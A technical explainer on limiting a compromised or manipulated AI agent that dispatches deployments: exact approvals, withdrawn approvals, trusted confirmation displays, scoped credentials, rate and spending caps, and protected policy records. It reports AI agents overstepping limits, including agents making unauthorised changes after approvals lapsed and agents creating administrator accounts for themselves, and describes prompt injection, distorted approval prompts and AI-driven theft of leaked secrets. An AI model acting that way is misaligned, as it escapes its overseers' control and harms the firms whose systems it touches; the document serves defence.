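Checking each kind of evidence separately would let some unapproved changes through. The paper gives the example of a ticket in a service system. Someone gives approval 3 for a change when the ticket is at version 7. The ticket moves to version 8, and someone gives approval 4 for the change at that version, then withdraws it, leaving approval 3 in place. Separate checks would find a live approval in approval 3 and the current version in the statement that came with approval 4. Both pieces of evidence are genuine and up to date, but no live approval covers the change at version 8.

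The mistake is in the order of the quantifiers. Let J stand for a justification, meaning one approval with the evidence issued for it, and k for a kind of evidence. The faulty check accepts the action if

for every k there is some J that supplies k,

whereas the correct one requires that

there is some J that supplies every k.

Each piece of evidence carries the identifier of its justification, which lets the target detect and reject evidence combined from different justifications. One complete justification is enough, so if two colleagues have each fully approved the billing deployment and one withdraws, the other's approval still authorizes it.

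A single lock works only where approvals and records are in the same system, and in the illustration they are not. For separate systems, Santos-Grueiro uses a reservation. The approval service confirms that the approval is live and issues a single-use pass for the exact action, valid for perhaps a second. The target accepts the pass and makes the change in one transaction. Someone may withdraw an approval too late to stop the change, because a pass that lasts τ seconds stays valid until it expires. If each machine's clock may be off by ε, the target could accept the pass up to τ + 2ε after its issue. The firm can shorten τ, but if τ is too short, passes will expire before they reach the target when the system is busy.

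### Tests, delays and proofs

The test closest to the billing deployment involved publishing code. Santos-Grueiro had agents on the coding platform OpenHands fix two old bugs in Requests, a Python library, and publish the results through a release service built for the experiment. In some runs, the service's owner silently withdrew the approval after the agent had read it. When the service checked only that the code repository was in the expected state, all 12 attempts to publish after a withdrawal reached production, and the published code passed its tests. These attempts were by GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. When the service also checked the approval at the moment of publication, it blocked all 12 attempts made after a withdrawal and allowed all 12 whose approval was still in force. After being blocked, the agents published to a separately approved staging system in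 11 of 12 runs, as their instructions directed, and stopped in the other.

Part of this result follows from the design, since a service that never checks the approval cannot detect its withdrawal. The runs are informative because nothing else flagged a problem. The code was sound, so a tester who looked only at the code would have recorded a success. The stricter check also allowed every legitimate release. Two other models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 4 31B, published in only 2 of 32 runs, so their results are of little use here.

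Another 300 runs compared ways of checking an approval when approvals and tickets belong to different services. Programs that reread the approval before writing caught every withdrawal that had already happened but missed every one that came just after the reread. The reservation caught both kinds, although in all these runs the withdrawal came before the approval service had issued a pass.

Telling an honest agent that an approval has been withdrawn also helps, though an attacker in control of the dispatcher would ignore the notice. When an approval or a fact behind it changed without any signal, GPT-5.6 Sol completed the task through an unauthorised change in 25 of 36 runs, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 30 of 36. With a plain notice, the figures fell to one and zero.

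CommitGate, the program that selects a complete justification, added only 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds to the typical admission check, compared with a simpler program that enforced the same rules. The complete path, including the reservation, took 47 to 57 milliseconds, which is negligible for a deployment that lasts minutes. Strict matching can cause more trouble than the delay. When 16 workers held passes for the same version of one record, the first write changed the version and the other 15 attempts failed. In another trial, a change to a field that the agent had not read invalidated an approval. An owner can avoid some of these refusals by tying approvals to particular facts instead of the whole record, but may then leave out a fact that matters.

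Santos-Grueiro also proved properties of the scheme in Lean, a system that checks each step of a proof by computer. The central theorem is that every change in the log had a complete, valid justification when it took effect. It assumes that every change passes through the checking target, that the check and the write are one indivisible step, and that the policy lists every fact that matters. The reservation result requires clocks that agree within a known bound, and the ticket result requires honest issuers who never reuse an identifier and whose signatures nobody can forge.

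None of these assumptions concerns the agent's behaviour, so the theorem applies to a captured dispatcher as well as an honest one. However, the theorem is about a mathematical model, and the proofs do not establish that the Python services match it. The two prototypes that passed authority between services did not meet the honest-issuer condition. Santos-Grueiro acknowledges that the developer of a competing system reports that a reimplementation of commit-time authorization let through invalid changes at a rate of 44.5%, but objects that the reimplementation used a different policy and target. A third party would need to run the original code to settle the matter.

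### Where each value came from

An action can match its approval exactly even though an attacker chose one of its values. For example, a model that prepares requests may copy a server address that an attacker planted in a log. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a second system by the same author, which checks the authority behind each field separately. A log of a failed test may supply the path of the file that failed, once trusted code has validated the path. The same log may not supply the approval status, determine which tool is used or trigger a second attempt. Its text may appear in a comment, where it has no effect on what runs.

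Before anything runs, a gate requires authority for every protected field, for the exact effect of any patch or command, and for the call itself, which needs a single-use permission. All of these must refer to the same written-out action, which Santos-Grueiro calls a manifest. Checking only a call's format let values from untrusted text into protected fields in all 192 test cases. With the full gate, Santos-Grueiro observed no unauthorised field, effect or call in 400 coding episodes. Agents completed 231 of the tasks safely. Of the other episodes, 73 produced model output that the system could not parse, 61 had an effect with no authorisation, and 35 ran an action with proper authority that did not solve the task.

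The two systems assume different attackers. Commit-time authorization treats the agent as fully untrusted. Context-to-Execution Integrity assumes that the attacker can plant text but cannot alter the program that hosts the agent, because that program records where each value came from. A captured dispatcher could falsify that record, so the field-by-field check is most useful where requests originate, before the dispatcher handles them. At that point, it guards against confused-deputy attacks. Even if the dispatcher is captured, a gate outside it can still compare the action with its manifest.

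### What the approver sees

A valid approval covers the action the approver signed, which may not be the one they meant to approve. People can't tell what a SHA-256 digest, usually written as 64 characters, refers to, so a program has to describe the signed content to them. If the dispatcher writes that description, the attacker can present a deletion as a restart and get a valid approval for the deletion. In the February 2025 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, signers approved a transaction that differed from the one on their screens. Two of the 17 advisories concern milder cases, in which Cursor and OpenClaw displayed a command without some of its arguments.

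In *The Verifiable Action Card*, Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026) built an independent display for confirming actions in web browsers operated by an AI agent. An attacker can use text on a web page to distort an ordinary confirmation prompt, either by padding it until the dangerous part is out of view or by leading the model to write a misleading summary. For the card, trusted code reads the destination, recipient, amount and file from the form that the browser is about to submit, without using the page's labels or the model's prose. The code also works out whether these details came from the user's instruction or from the page, and shows the result in the browser's own frame, which the page cannot alter. The default answer is no, and the browser compares the action with the approved one again when sending it.

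On a benchmark of 24 scenarios, attacks without the card succeeded at least 68% of the time on every model, according to the abstract (the introduction gives 80%). No attack succeeded with the card, and agents using it completed 78% of the legitimate tasks. Irshad and colleagues used a program in place of the human approver, so they tested whether the card describes the action truthfully, but not whether people would read it.

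In the example, the approval service should fetch the package by its digest, compare it with the running version, and show the colleague the changed code, the target and the number of copies. For compiled software, the build system must also confirm that the package came from that code. The service can show the engineer's note, "fixes rounding on invoices", next to these details, marked as the engineer's own words. The service must build the display from the same content that it signs, and the dispatcher must be unable to change the display or the signed content.

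### An exact approval of a bad action

The approver may read an accurate description and still decide badly. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave each of 80 unpaid volunteers one of four displays and asked them to judge 12 requests, half of them unsafe. In the paper's main example, a user lets an agent send an auditor only summary totals. The agent earlier copied raw invoice rows into report.csv and now asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, and the file's name isn't suspicious.

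| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's original restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with their combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Volunteers who saw exactly what would run still approved more than four in ten of the unsafe requests. Showing the history and the original restriction helped. Stating the consequence may have helped further. After statistical adjustment, it improved on the log by 7.9 percentage points, but the plausible range runs from 3.8 points worse to 19.7 points better. Hossain and colleagues call their analysis exploratory. The volunteers had nothing at stake, so they may have been less careful than a colleague who would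 have to repair the damage. But half of their requests were unsafe, and an approver at a firm may see hundreds of safe ones in a row and stop looking closely.

Exact approvals can make it more likely that a person misses how several actions add up, because they judge each one separately. A colleague might approve a billing version on Monday that copies invoices into a reports folder, then on Wednesday approve a setting that shares the folder with an outside accountant. Software can help by tracking which data went into which file. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that does this, and it detected 89.2% of 120 violations in their benchmark. A gateway that checks only the six fields would admit all 120 if someone had approved each action.

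## How should the dispatcher's credentials be limited?

An owner can limit a credential by the actions and resources it covers, who may accept it, who may present it, how long it lasts, and how much its holder may do or spend in a given time. These limits matter even with a gateway that checks exact approvals, because the gateway controls only the requests that pass through it. If the dispatcher can reach a target by another route, an attacker can do whatever the dispatcher's credentials allow there. Some actions, such as the restarts in Tier 1, also need no approval.

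### Actions and resources

The dispatcher in the illustration has to restart, rescale and deploy services, delete customer records and change keys. It never has to create accounts or delete backups, so its credentials should allow neither. Administrators in a hurry often pick a ready-made role instead, such as Contributor on Microsoft's Azure cloud, which lets its holder create, change and delete nearly every kind of resource.

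Biometric Update's *Microsoft traces automated Azure destruction to compromised machine identities* describes what an attacker did with that role. The attacker, which Microsoft calls Storm-3168, had taken over two service principals, the accounts that programs use to access Azure. It used one to attempt more than 150 destructive or credential-related operations in 35 minutes, including more than 100 attempts to delete storage accounts in about seven minutes. It deleted most of the storage accounts it targeted, but resource locks and deletion protection on the storage stopped some attempts. Azure's locks help here because the Contributor role does not include the right to remove them.

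Even a carefully chosen list of rights tends to grow, since each new task adds a right and few people go back to remove one. Amazon's cloud offers a permissions boundary for this, a second list that sets the most an account may ever do. If G is the set of actions that administrators have granted to the account and B is the boundary, the account can perform only the actions in

G ∩ B.

If an engineer later adds the right to create accounts to the dispatcher's granted permissions (G), the dispatcher still can't use it unless the boundary (B) also includes that right. An administrator can also let a program create accounts only if every new account carries the same boundary. This rule targets the method OpenAI's agents used in June, when they created new administrator accounts for themselves. The boundary doesn't limit some permissions that are attached to a resource instead of to the account.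 The dispatcher must also have no right to edit its own boundary.

### One token for every step

On GitHub, a job's permissions can be correct for the job but too broad for most of the code in it. A job is a series of steps, many of which run actions, reusable programs that third parties often write. GitHub gives each job one temporary token for the project's code repository. The owner can set the token's permissions for the whole repository, for a workflow (a file that defines one or more jobs) or for one job, but not for a single step. Every step can use the token, so each step gets every permission that any step in the job needs.

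*Granite* (Moazen, Ahmadian and Balliu, 2026) gives an example adapted from the activeadmin project. One step of a job fetches the code, another lists the files that someone proposes to change, and the last posts comments on the proposal. All three steps can write, although only the commenting step needs to.

The step that lists the files runs the action tj-actions/changed-files. In March 2025 an attacker took it over and pointed its version labels at malicious code, so projects that relied on those labels ran that code in their jobs. The code read credentials from the runner's memory and printed them in the jobs' logs. The attack affected an estimated 23,000 repositories. In 2026, compromised packages from npm, a public library of JavaScript code, stole jobs' tokens and used their write permission to save stolen secrets in the victims' repositories.

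An owner could put each step in its own job, but jobs do not share files, so someone would have to rewrite the workflow to pass data between them. Giving a step its own narrow token does not help, because the runner still exposes the job's token to that step.

Researchers at KTH and Chalmers in Sweden built Granite, a modified version of the GitHub runner that customers can operate on their own machines. A separate controller holds the job's token, and each step receives a stand-in that GitHub does not accept and that expires when the step ends. When a step sends a request to GitHub, the controller identifies the step, works out which permission the request needs and checks whether the step's policy includes it. If so, the controller swaps in the real token and forwards the request. It refuses any request it cannot classify.

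Moazen and colleagues examined 12,915 jobs from 500 workflows in popular repositories, using a catalogue of the permissions that common actions need. In 5,986 jobs, or 46.3%, at least one step would hold a permission that only another step needed, even if the owner had given the job exactly what its steps required. The 12,915 jobs include some with only one step and some whose actions are missing from the catalogue. Among the 6,175 jobs for which the catalogue covered several steps, the share is 97%. But much of the excess is harmless, because it only lets steps read what anyone can read in a public repository. When the researchers ran 39 of the overprivileged jobs, 38 had steps with unused permissions, but only 14 did once those read permissions were excluded.

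The researchers identified 42 overprivileged jobs and ran ten attacks on ten of them, in private copies of the repositories. All ten succeeded with GitHub's ordinary runner. None succeeded with Granite, although seven also tried to get around its protections. Across the 42 jobs, Granite removed write access from about 83.3% of the steps that had held it, based on rounded averages of six steps per job with write access and one that needed it. Adding up the results for each job gives 195 of 235 steps, or 83.0%. Steps took 7.9% longer on average with Granite. Of 40 test jobs that worked on the ordinary runner, 39 also worked with Granite. The other needed access to the machine's container software, which Granite withholds because a step could use it to escape.

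An attacker can still choose one of the 40 steps that keep their write access, because Granite does not stop a step from misusing a permission it needs. Granite also covers only the job's own token, not cloud keys, personal access tokens and other secrets of the kind the March 2025 attacker took. It can draft a policy by observing a job's runs, but if an action already misuses a permission during those runs, the draft will allow the misuse unless a reviewer notices it.

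GitHub acknowledged the benefits of step-level permissions when the researchers presented their findings. It is now working to make published actions unchangeable, which would prevent version labels from being redirected but would not change the shared token.

### Write permission that includes approval

One of the ten attacks approved and merged a pull request, which is a proposed change to a project's code. The approval needed no permission with "approve" in its name, because GitHub's permission to write pull requests covers comments, edits and reviews, and a review can be an approval. A dispatcher given this permission to post comments such as "deployed at 14:05" on an engineer's pull request can therefore also approve it, even though a design document would still describe the dispatcher as unable to approve anything.

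The owner of a GitHub repository or organisation can prevent the token GitHub issues to jobs from approving pull requests by turning off "Allow GitHub Actions to create and approve pull requests" in the Actions settings. A job with write permission can then still comment on pull requests but can't open or approve them. Because the setting controls both opening and approving, a firm whose pipeline has to open pull requests, perhaps to update software packages, must leave it on and allow approvals too.

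Such a firm can require a review from a code owner, a person or team listed in a repository file as responsible for that part of the code. An approval from the pipeline's account does not satisfy this rule, as long as the dispatcher cannot edit the file. GitHub also stops authors from approving their own pull requests, but an attacker who controls two accounts can open the request with one and approve it with the other. The Actions setting does not apply to personal access tokens or separately installed apps, so the firm has to check those one by one.

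In the illustration, a separate service handles deployment approvals, so an approving review on GitHub would not release anything. It could still help an attacker merge altered code into the billing service, and a colleague might then approve that code for deployment in good faith.

### Who may accept a token and who may present it

If the dispatcher uses the same token for the run log and the customer database, anyone who controls the run log can present that token to the database. To prevent this, the issuer writes into each token the name of the system that should accept it (the token's audience), and the database refuses tokens that name any other system.

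OAuth, the family of standards that most web services use to grant access, includes a way to obtain such tokens in its Token Exchange standard (RFC 8693, from 2020). The dispatcher sends a general token to an authorisation server and asks for another that works at one named target, usually with fewer rights. The standard doesn't specify which exchanges the server should allow, so the firm has to write those rules. An attacker who controls the dispatcher can ask for a token for each permitted target in turn. The audience limit therefore protects the database if the run log is compromised, but does little if the dispatcher is compromised.

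Most tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy. A sender-constrained token also requires a private key. In one version, DPoP (RFC 9449, from 2023), the authorisation server ties the token to the dispatcher's public key, and the dispatcher signs a short proof for every request, stating the method, address and time. Someone who finds the token in a log cannot produce this proof. An older standard, RFC 8705, achieves the same result by tying the token to the certificate the dispatcher uses to open an encrypted connection.

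An attacker inside the dispatcher can request signatures just as the dispatcher does. But if the key is in a hardware module that never releases it, the attacker has to keep working through the dispatcher's machine, and the firm can end the access by disconnecting that machine. The attacker might still sign proofs in advance and use them later from elsewhere. DPoP lets the target prevent this by requiring each proof to include a value that the target recently issued.

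### Narrow credentials or none

Security engineers disagree about whether a dispatcher should hold narrow credentials or none. In the second design, a broker keeps the credentials and applies them to requests it has checked, as Granite's controller does.

If a broker holds the credentials, an attacker who compromises the dispatcher cannot copy them. In March 2026, attackers stole a key for AI models from METR by asking an agent for it. An agent behind a broker would have had nothing useful to reveal. A broker also makes it pointless to go around the gateway. In Granite's tests, requests that bypassed the controller reached GitHub with only the stand-in token, and GitHub refused them. The first section requires every route to pass through the gateway, which is much easier to achieve if targets reject the dispatcher's requests on any other route.

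Narrow credentials need no extra component that can fail or contain mistakes. A broker is such a component, and it has to interpret every request it might allow. Granite's controller, for example, decrypts all traffic to GitHub, matches it against 259 address patterns and handles several ways of presenting a token. This takes about 3,900 lines of code for one target, and the firm in the illustration has several.

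Critics of brokers also object that whoever breaks into one gets everything. An intrusion that Microsoft disclosed in May 2026 supports this objection. @IT's *攻撃者はEntra IDから本番Azureへどう到達した？* (2026) recounts how a group that Microsoft calls Storm-2949 tried to enter a company's main web application directly and failed. One of the users the group had compromised was an owner of a key vault, which stores passwords and keys. The group changed the vault's access rules and read many of its secrets. Microsoft assesses that the group then used those secrets to enter the application.

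A key vault gives secrets to its readers, whereas a broker need only return the result of a request, so an ordinary caller learns less. But the intruders succeeded by using an owner's rights, and a broker's owner could change its rules in the same way. The firm should therefore not give ownership to accounts that people use every day. It can also run separate brokers for deployments and the database, each with credentials for only its own target.

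The risk a broker adds depends on what the gateway can already do. In the illustration, the dispatcher sends its credentials through the gateway. If they are bearer tokens, an attacker who controls the gateway can copy them as they pass, so giving the gateway the credentials adds little risk. With sender-constrained tokens, the attacker would also need the dispatcher's key to reuse them, so moving the credentials into the gateway would reduce the number of components the attacker has to compromise from two to one.

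A broker can also be misused, as Hardy's compiler was. Moazen and colleagues point out that a malicious step can alter files that a later step, using its own permission, saves to the repository. The controller forwards the later step's request because both the step and the request are permitted. Narrow credentials have the same weakness, since the later step would also save the altered files if it held its own token. An approval tied to the digest of the files would catch the change in either design.

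For deployments and deletions, the firm should use a broker with narrow credentials. The gateway can act as the broker because it already checks those requests and can attach the credential after the check. The dispatcher then needs only a key that identifies it to the gateway. For reading service status, a short-lived token that allows nothing else is simpler, and a broker would add little.

### Lifetimes and the speed of attacks

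GitHub invalidates a job's token when the job ends, so a copy in an old log is useless. But a key without an expiry date is dangerous for as long as any copy exists. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, placed nine credentials in a simulated repository and gave an AI agent access to the repository. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (2026), the agent found eight in every run in which it investigated, including a key that the developer had removed in the next change but that was still in the repository's history. The owner of a leaked key therefore has to withdraw it, not just delete it from a file.

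By then, attackers were doing the same search for real. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (5 November 2026) reported that they were using ARTEX, a tool in which AI agents carry out break-ins, to look for application secrets on GitHub. In one intrusion, an agent found a secret, signed in as the application and began taking data from a key vault five minutes after the search started. Some of its requests failed because they used the wrong version of Azure's interface, but it succeeded with the right version about 28 seconds later.

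Other intrusions varied in speed. Infosecurity Magazine's *CyberStrikeAI Used to Compromise ISP and Access Customer Data* describes a case in which intruders queried an internet provider's customer records within minutes. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) summarises another fast case, reported by Google's researchers. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) describes the slowest intrusion in the table, carried out by Storm-0940, a group that Microsoft links to the Chinese state.

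| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the search for leaked secrets | First data taken from the key vault | 5 minutes |
| First detected activity at the internet provider | Query of customer records | 7 minutes |
| Compromised account | Deep access to the system | 15 minutes |
| First targeting of an organisation | Privileged access | Under 3 hours |

The attack times in the table are measured from different starting points, and companies tend to publish their most striking cases. Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) stresses that the five-minute figure is a single observation, not an average. Still, a token that lasts an hour would have remained valid throughout every attack in the table except the slowest.

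Shorter token lifetimes would not have protected the key vault, because the agent had found the application's client secret and could have used it to request a new token whenever one expired. Such secrets often last for months. Infobae reports that Microsoft recommends managed identities, in which Azure supplies a program's credentials, so developers have no secret to leave in their code. If the application did not need the vault, its owner could also have denied it access, a limit that works no matter how fast the attacker is.

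A captured dispatcher can renew its tokens too. Let D be the time from the capture until the firm stops the renewals, and ℓ the lifetime of a token. The attacker's access lasts at most

T = D + ℓ,

unless the targets also check for withdrawn tokens. If the firm needs 75 minutes to notice the attack and disable the account, 15-minute tokens end the access after 90 minutes. Microsoft's ordinary access tokens last between 60 and 90 minutes by default, which could extend it to 165. Cutting ℓ from 15 minutes to five would save only ten minutes and would require three times as many renewals, each of which fails if the authorisation server is down. The firm would gain more by reducing D.

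Fast attacks may be easier to notice. Storm-0940 made more than 151,000 failed sign-in attempts during one campaign, peaking at 2,900 a minute. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre wrote in November 2026 that such tools "trade stealth for speed", but expects that future ones may be quieter.

### How many actions fit into 90 minutes?

A rate limit determines how much an attacker can do before losing access. The example allows 20 restarts or rescalings an hour, which suggests 30 in 90 minutes, but the true maximum depends on how the gateway counts them.

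If the gateway limits the attacker to 20 actions in any 60-minute period, a 90-minute attack allows 40 actions, with 20 at the start and 20 an hour later. If the gateway instead resets its count at the start of each clock hour, an attack from 12:59 to 14:29 spans three clock hours. The attacker can then perform 20 actions before 13:00, 20 between 13:00 and 14:00, and 20 after 14:00, for a total of 60.

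Let L be the limit, W the length of the counting period and T the length of the attack. Rounding T/W up to the next whole number gives ⌈T/W⌉, and the most that an attacker can do is

L × ⌈T/W⌉ with a sliding window, and L × (⌈T/W⌉ + 1) with fixed periods.

Many services use a third method, the token bucket, in which a "token" is a permit for one action, not a credential. The bucket holds up to 20 permits and gains one every three minutes. An attacker who finds it full can take 20 actions at once and 29 more by the 87th minute, for a total of 49. Only a rule that keeps actions at least three minutes apart limits the attacker to the expected 30.

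| How the gateway counts | Most actions in 90 minutes | Most actions in 165 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| At least three minutes between actions | 30 | 55 |
| Sliding window of 60 minutes | 40 | 60 |
| Bucket of 20 permits | 49 | 74 |
| Fixed clock hours | 60 | 80 |

The earlier figure of 160 restarts by 8 a.m. was right for an attack that began at midnight. With fixed clock hours, an attacker who arrived at 11:59 p.m. could make 180. Even spacing gives the lowest number, but it would make an engineer wait almost an hour to restart 20 services after a power failure. A sliding window allows all 20 restarts at once and is the better choice for most firms.

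The gateway has to count by account, not by token. Storm-3168 used five tokens for the service principal that did the damage. If each token had its own allowance of 20 an hour, five tokens would allow 100 an hour.

To turn these numbers into harm, write Nₐ for the most times that the attacker can perform action a before access ends, and hₐ for the worst harm from doing it once. The total is then at most

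Σ Nₐ × hₐ,

summed over the actions open to the attacker, provided that the harms simply add up. If a restart interrupts one service for a minute, 40 restarts cost 40 minutes of interruption across the firm. Rescaling the billing service to zero copies could take it down for the whole 90 minutes with a single action, and a rate limit has no effect on that. The firm needs a separate limit on the action's values, such as a minimum of two copies.

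### A ceiling on spending

For a dispatcher that calls AI models or rents computers, the largest harm may be financial. METR (2026) described such a case in an August security update. In March, one of its researchers was running agents on a personal rented server behind a Google sign-in page. A flaw in the app silently turned off the sign-in and left the server open to the internet for several days. Attackers obtained an API key and used it for three weeks, consuming credits worth about $600,000. METR lost no money because the model's developer had provided the credits for free.

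That gift helps explain why nobody noticed. METR had no bill to check and, at the time, no way to put a spending limit on keys of this sort. Its staff routinely ran large evaluations and were used to spurious errors about usage limits. Not everyone could see on the internal dashboard which requests had hit a limit.

The theft averaged about $28,600 a day. A daily cap of $500 would have limited the loss over 21 days to $10,500, and a $5,000 cap would have limited it to $105,000. Either total could have been one day's allowance higher if the cap reset at midnight and the theft spanned 22 calendar dates. A $30,000 cap, which is above the daily average, might have blocked almost nothing.

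METR could hardly have capped its whole account at $500, because its evaluations use far more than that. It would have needed a separate key with a low cap for the researcher's small project, and keys with higher caps for evaluations while they ran. The researchers' use would also have counted towards the cap, which would have left less for a thief but let the thief stop legitimate work by using up the allowance. The resulting errors might have helped staff notice the theft sooner, although people who see many false errors could have dismissed these too.

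METR has since added spending alerts to its keys where possible. At the theft's average rate, an alert that someone acted on after eight hours would have limited the loss to about $9,500, slightly less than three weeks of losses under a $500 cap. However, an alert helps only if somebody reads and believes it, while a cap limits the loss automatically.

The same calculation is starker for a small customer. Maruccia, in *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000*, reports that three developers in Mexico claim someone used their Gemini API key for two days in February and ran up $82,314 in charges. They normally spent about $180 a month, or $6 a day. A cap of $20 a day would have limited the bill to $60, even if the 48 hours had touched three calendar dates. Google's position was that customers are responsible for securing their own credentials.

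A cap that depends on billing records may act too late. The Mexican developers' bill grew by an average of about $1,700 an hour, so a four-hour lag in the records would have allowed nearly $7,000 in extra charges. A gateway can avoid the delay by counting the highest possible cost of each request against the cap before forwarding it, then crediting back the unused part.

Some commercial gateways already offer such limits. Fastly's *Virtual Keys* documentation describes keys that authenticate requests to AI models through the company's gateway. Each key can have an expiry date and per-minute limits on requests and tokens (the pieces of text a model processes). A per-minute limit still allows a lot of spending. At $10 per million tokens, 100,000 tokens a minute costs $1,440 a day, or $30,240 over three weeks. Fastly also offers a spending limit, but the owner has to turn it on in a separate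 step after creating the key, and until then anyone who steals the key can spend without that limit.

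## Which rules and records must the dispatcher be unable to change?

The dispatcher must be unable to change the spending cap, the limit of 20 restarts an hour, the permissions boundary or the approvals themselves. Each is an entry in a file or database, so an attacker who could edit it would not need to get around it, because the gateway would enforce the edited version.

The firm in the illustration has seven kinds of record to protect.

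| Record | What a write would gain the attacker | Who should hold the write right |
|---|---|---|
| Tier policy | Deletions without approval, or unlimited restarts | Two policy owners, who both sign each version |
| List of approvers | An approver's account under the attacker's control | The staff who manage accounts |
| Approval records | Invented approvals, later expiry times or reusable single-use numbers | The approval service; the gateway may only mark numbers as used |
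| Access grants | More rights for the dispatcher or for a new account | Access administrators |
| Pipeline definitions | Code that runs under the pipeline's identity | Engineers, after a code owner's review |
| The dispatcher's code and instructions | Control that survives a change of credentials | A release process for which the dispatcher has no credentials |
| Log | A way to hide an action or blame someone else | The gateway, which can add receipts but not edit them; the dispatcher may only add to its own run log |

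A write path may go through another component, as the one through the pipeline repository did, or it may be a restore from backup. Restoring last year's approver list would put a colleague who has since left back on it, so the right to restore a record counts as a right to write it.

The dispatcher must be unable to change its own code. Otherwise, an attacker who controls the running program could alter the code and obtain the new credentials when the firm eventually restarts it. This restriction matters even more when the compromise is partial. Injected text may steer an AI model for a single task, but if the model can edit its own standing instructions, the text can steer every later task as well. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated reviewer that decides on a coding agent's actions in place of the user. By default, the reviewer blocks the agent's attempts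 to change its own permission settings, disable logging or install anything that would let it return later.

### Those who certify and those who run

Clark and Wilson's 1987 paper contains a general rule for assigning these write rights. In their model, users never edit important data directly. They run procedures, such as posting a payment, and someone must first certify that the procedure leaves the accounts in a valid state. The system keeps a list of entries (u, p, D), each of which allows user u to run procedure p on the data D. Only someone who may certify p can change its entries, and that person may not run p. In symbols, no x may satisfy

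certify(x, p) and run(x, p).

Whoever runs a procedure must not be able to change or certify it. Otherwise, a clerk could write a procedure that pays the clerk's own account, certify it and run it. The dispatcher runs deployments, so it must not be able to change the deployment procedure, the procedure's tier or the list of accounts that can use it. The rule also applies to people, so the engineers who sign the tier policy should not be able to use the dispatcher's credentials. A firm with four engineers may be unable to separate these roles, but it can still require a second signature for every policy change. The rule does not protect against a certifier who makes a mistake or conspires with the person who runs the procedure.

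Kubernetes, software that runs programs across clusters of machines, enforces a weaker rule automatically. In Kubernetes, a role is a list of permissions, and a binding gives a role to an account. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* says that the system generally stops users from creating a role with more rights than they have themselves. *Getting Into A Bind with Kubernetes* (raesene, 2021) explains that an account that can create bindings likewise cannot give anyone a role containing rights that the account lacks. An attacker who takes over an account that needs to create roles or bindings can hand out the rights it has but cannot add to them.

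The "escalate" and "bind" permissions switch these checks off. An account with "escalate" can write a role with rights the account lacks, and an account with "bind" can assign an existing role with such rights. Administrators sometimes grant these permissions to an installer, because new software often comes with its own roles. A dispatcher with either permission can in effect set its own access, so the firm should grant it neither. The firm should also withhold "impersonate", which lets an account act as another user.

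If the dispatcher can create bindings, then even with the checks on, it could pass its present rights to a new account that still works after the dispatcher's own credentials stop working. The checks also compare permissions one by one without working out what each makes possible. Kubernetes warns that access to the "proxy" part of a machine's record allows commands to run in every workload on that machine, and that it bypasses both the audit log and the checks on incoming changes. An administrator reading a list of permissions could easily miss that, so the firm still has to calculate the reachable set.

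### A check that came too late

OpenZeppelin publishes free code for smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain and often control money. Its TimelockController contract delays powerful changes by a project's administrators, giving the team time to react to a stolen account and users time to leave. An account with the proposer role schedules an operation, and after the delay an account with the executor role triggers it. OpenZeppelin's *TimelockController Vulnerability Post-mortem* describes the executor's "sole responsibility" as triggering what the proposer has already defined. Some projects left the executor role open to everyone because it supposedly involved no decisions.

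An executor that is not also a proposer is a dispatcher that cannot approve. The timelock is the dispatcher's gateway and also stores the rules.

In August 2021 a researcher known as Zb3 reported that an executor could take over the timelock. The flaw, CVE-2021-39167, received the maximum severity score of 10. The function for executing a batch ran its calls before checking that a proposer had scheduled the batch and that the delay had passed. This order is less risky on a blockchain, where a failed check undoes everything the transaction has done, so an unscheduled batch should have changed nothing.

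The reasoning fails if a batch can change the result of its own check. The timelock held the administrator role over its own settings, so anyone who wanted to change the roles or the delay had to do so through a timelock operation. A batch could therefore change the timelock's rules. It could set the delay to zero and have itself scheduled before the check ran, so the check found a properly scheduled batch.

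Let s be the state of the contract before a batch b, and b(s) the state after it. Write Ready(b, s) if, in state s, a proposer has scheduled b and the delay has passed. The faulty function accepted b if

Ready(b, b(s)),

and the repaired one accepts it only if

Ready(b, s) and Ready(b, b(s)).

The fix added a second copy of the same check before the first call. OpenZeppelin kept the later check because a call inside a batch might otherwise restart the batch before the first run finished and carry it out more than once.

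OpenZeppelin found 316 copies of the contract on five blockchain networks.

| Severity | Who held the executor role | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Anyone | 9 |
| High | At least one account that was not also a proposer | 38 |
| Medium | Several accounts, all of them also proposers | 33 |
| Low | One account, which was also the proposer | 236 |

The flaw mattered even in the last group, where it let a project's own team skip the delay meant to protect its users. OpenZeppelin found no assets at risk in the nine critical copies. The only use of the flaw it knows of was by a project's own team, which removed the public executor without waiting out the delay. Immunefi, which relayed the report, also mentions no malicious use in its *OpenZeppelin Reentrancy Bugfix Review*.

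*TimelockController vulnerability in OpenZeppelin Contracts* (GitHub Advisory Database, 2021) recommended that owners who could not yet move to a fixed version remove every executor that was not also a proposer. This was sound advice even though it gave up the separation of duties, because the flaw gave a separate executor all the proposer's power, and the executor's key was probably less carefully guarded. For a permanent repair, owners had to move their assets, ownership and roles to a new copy of the contract.

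OpenZeppelin required a second maintainer to review every change, and its tests ran every line of TimelockController. But running every line does not show what happens when a batch rewrites the rules that the last line checks.

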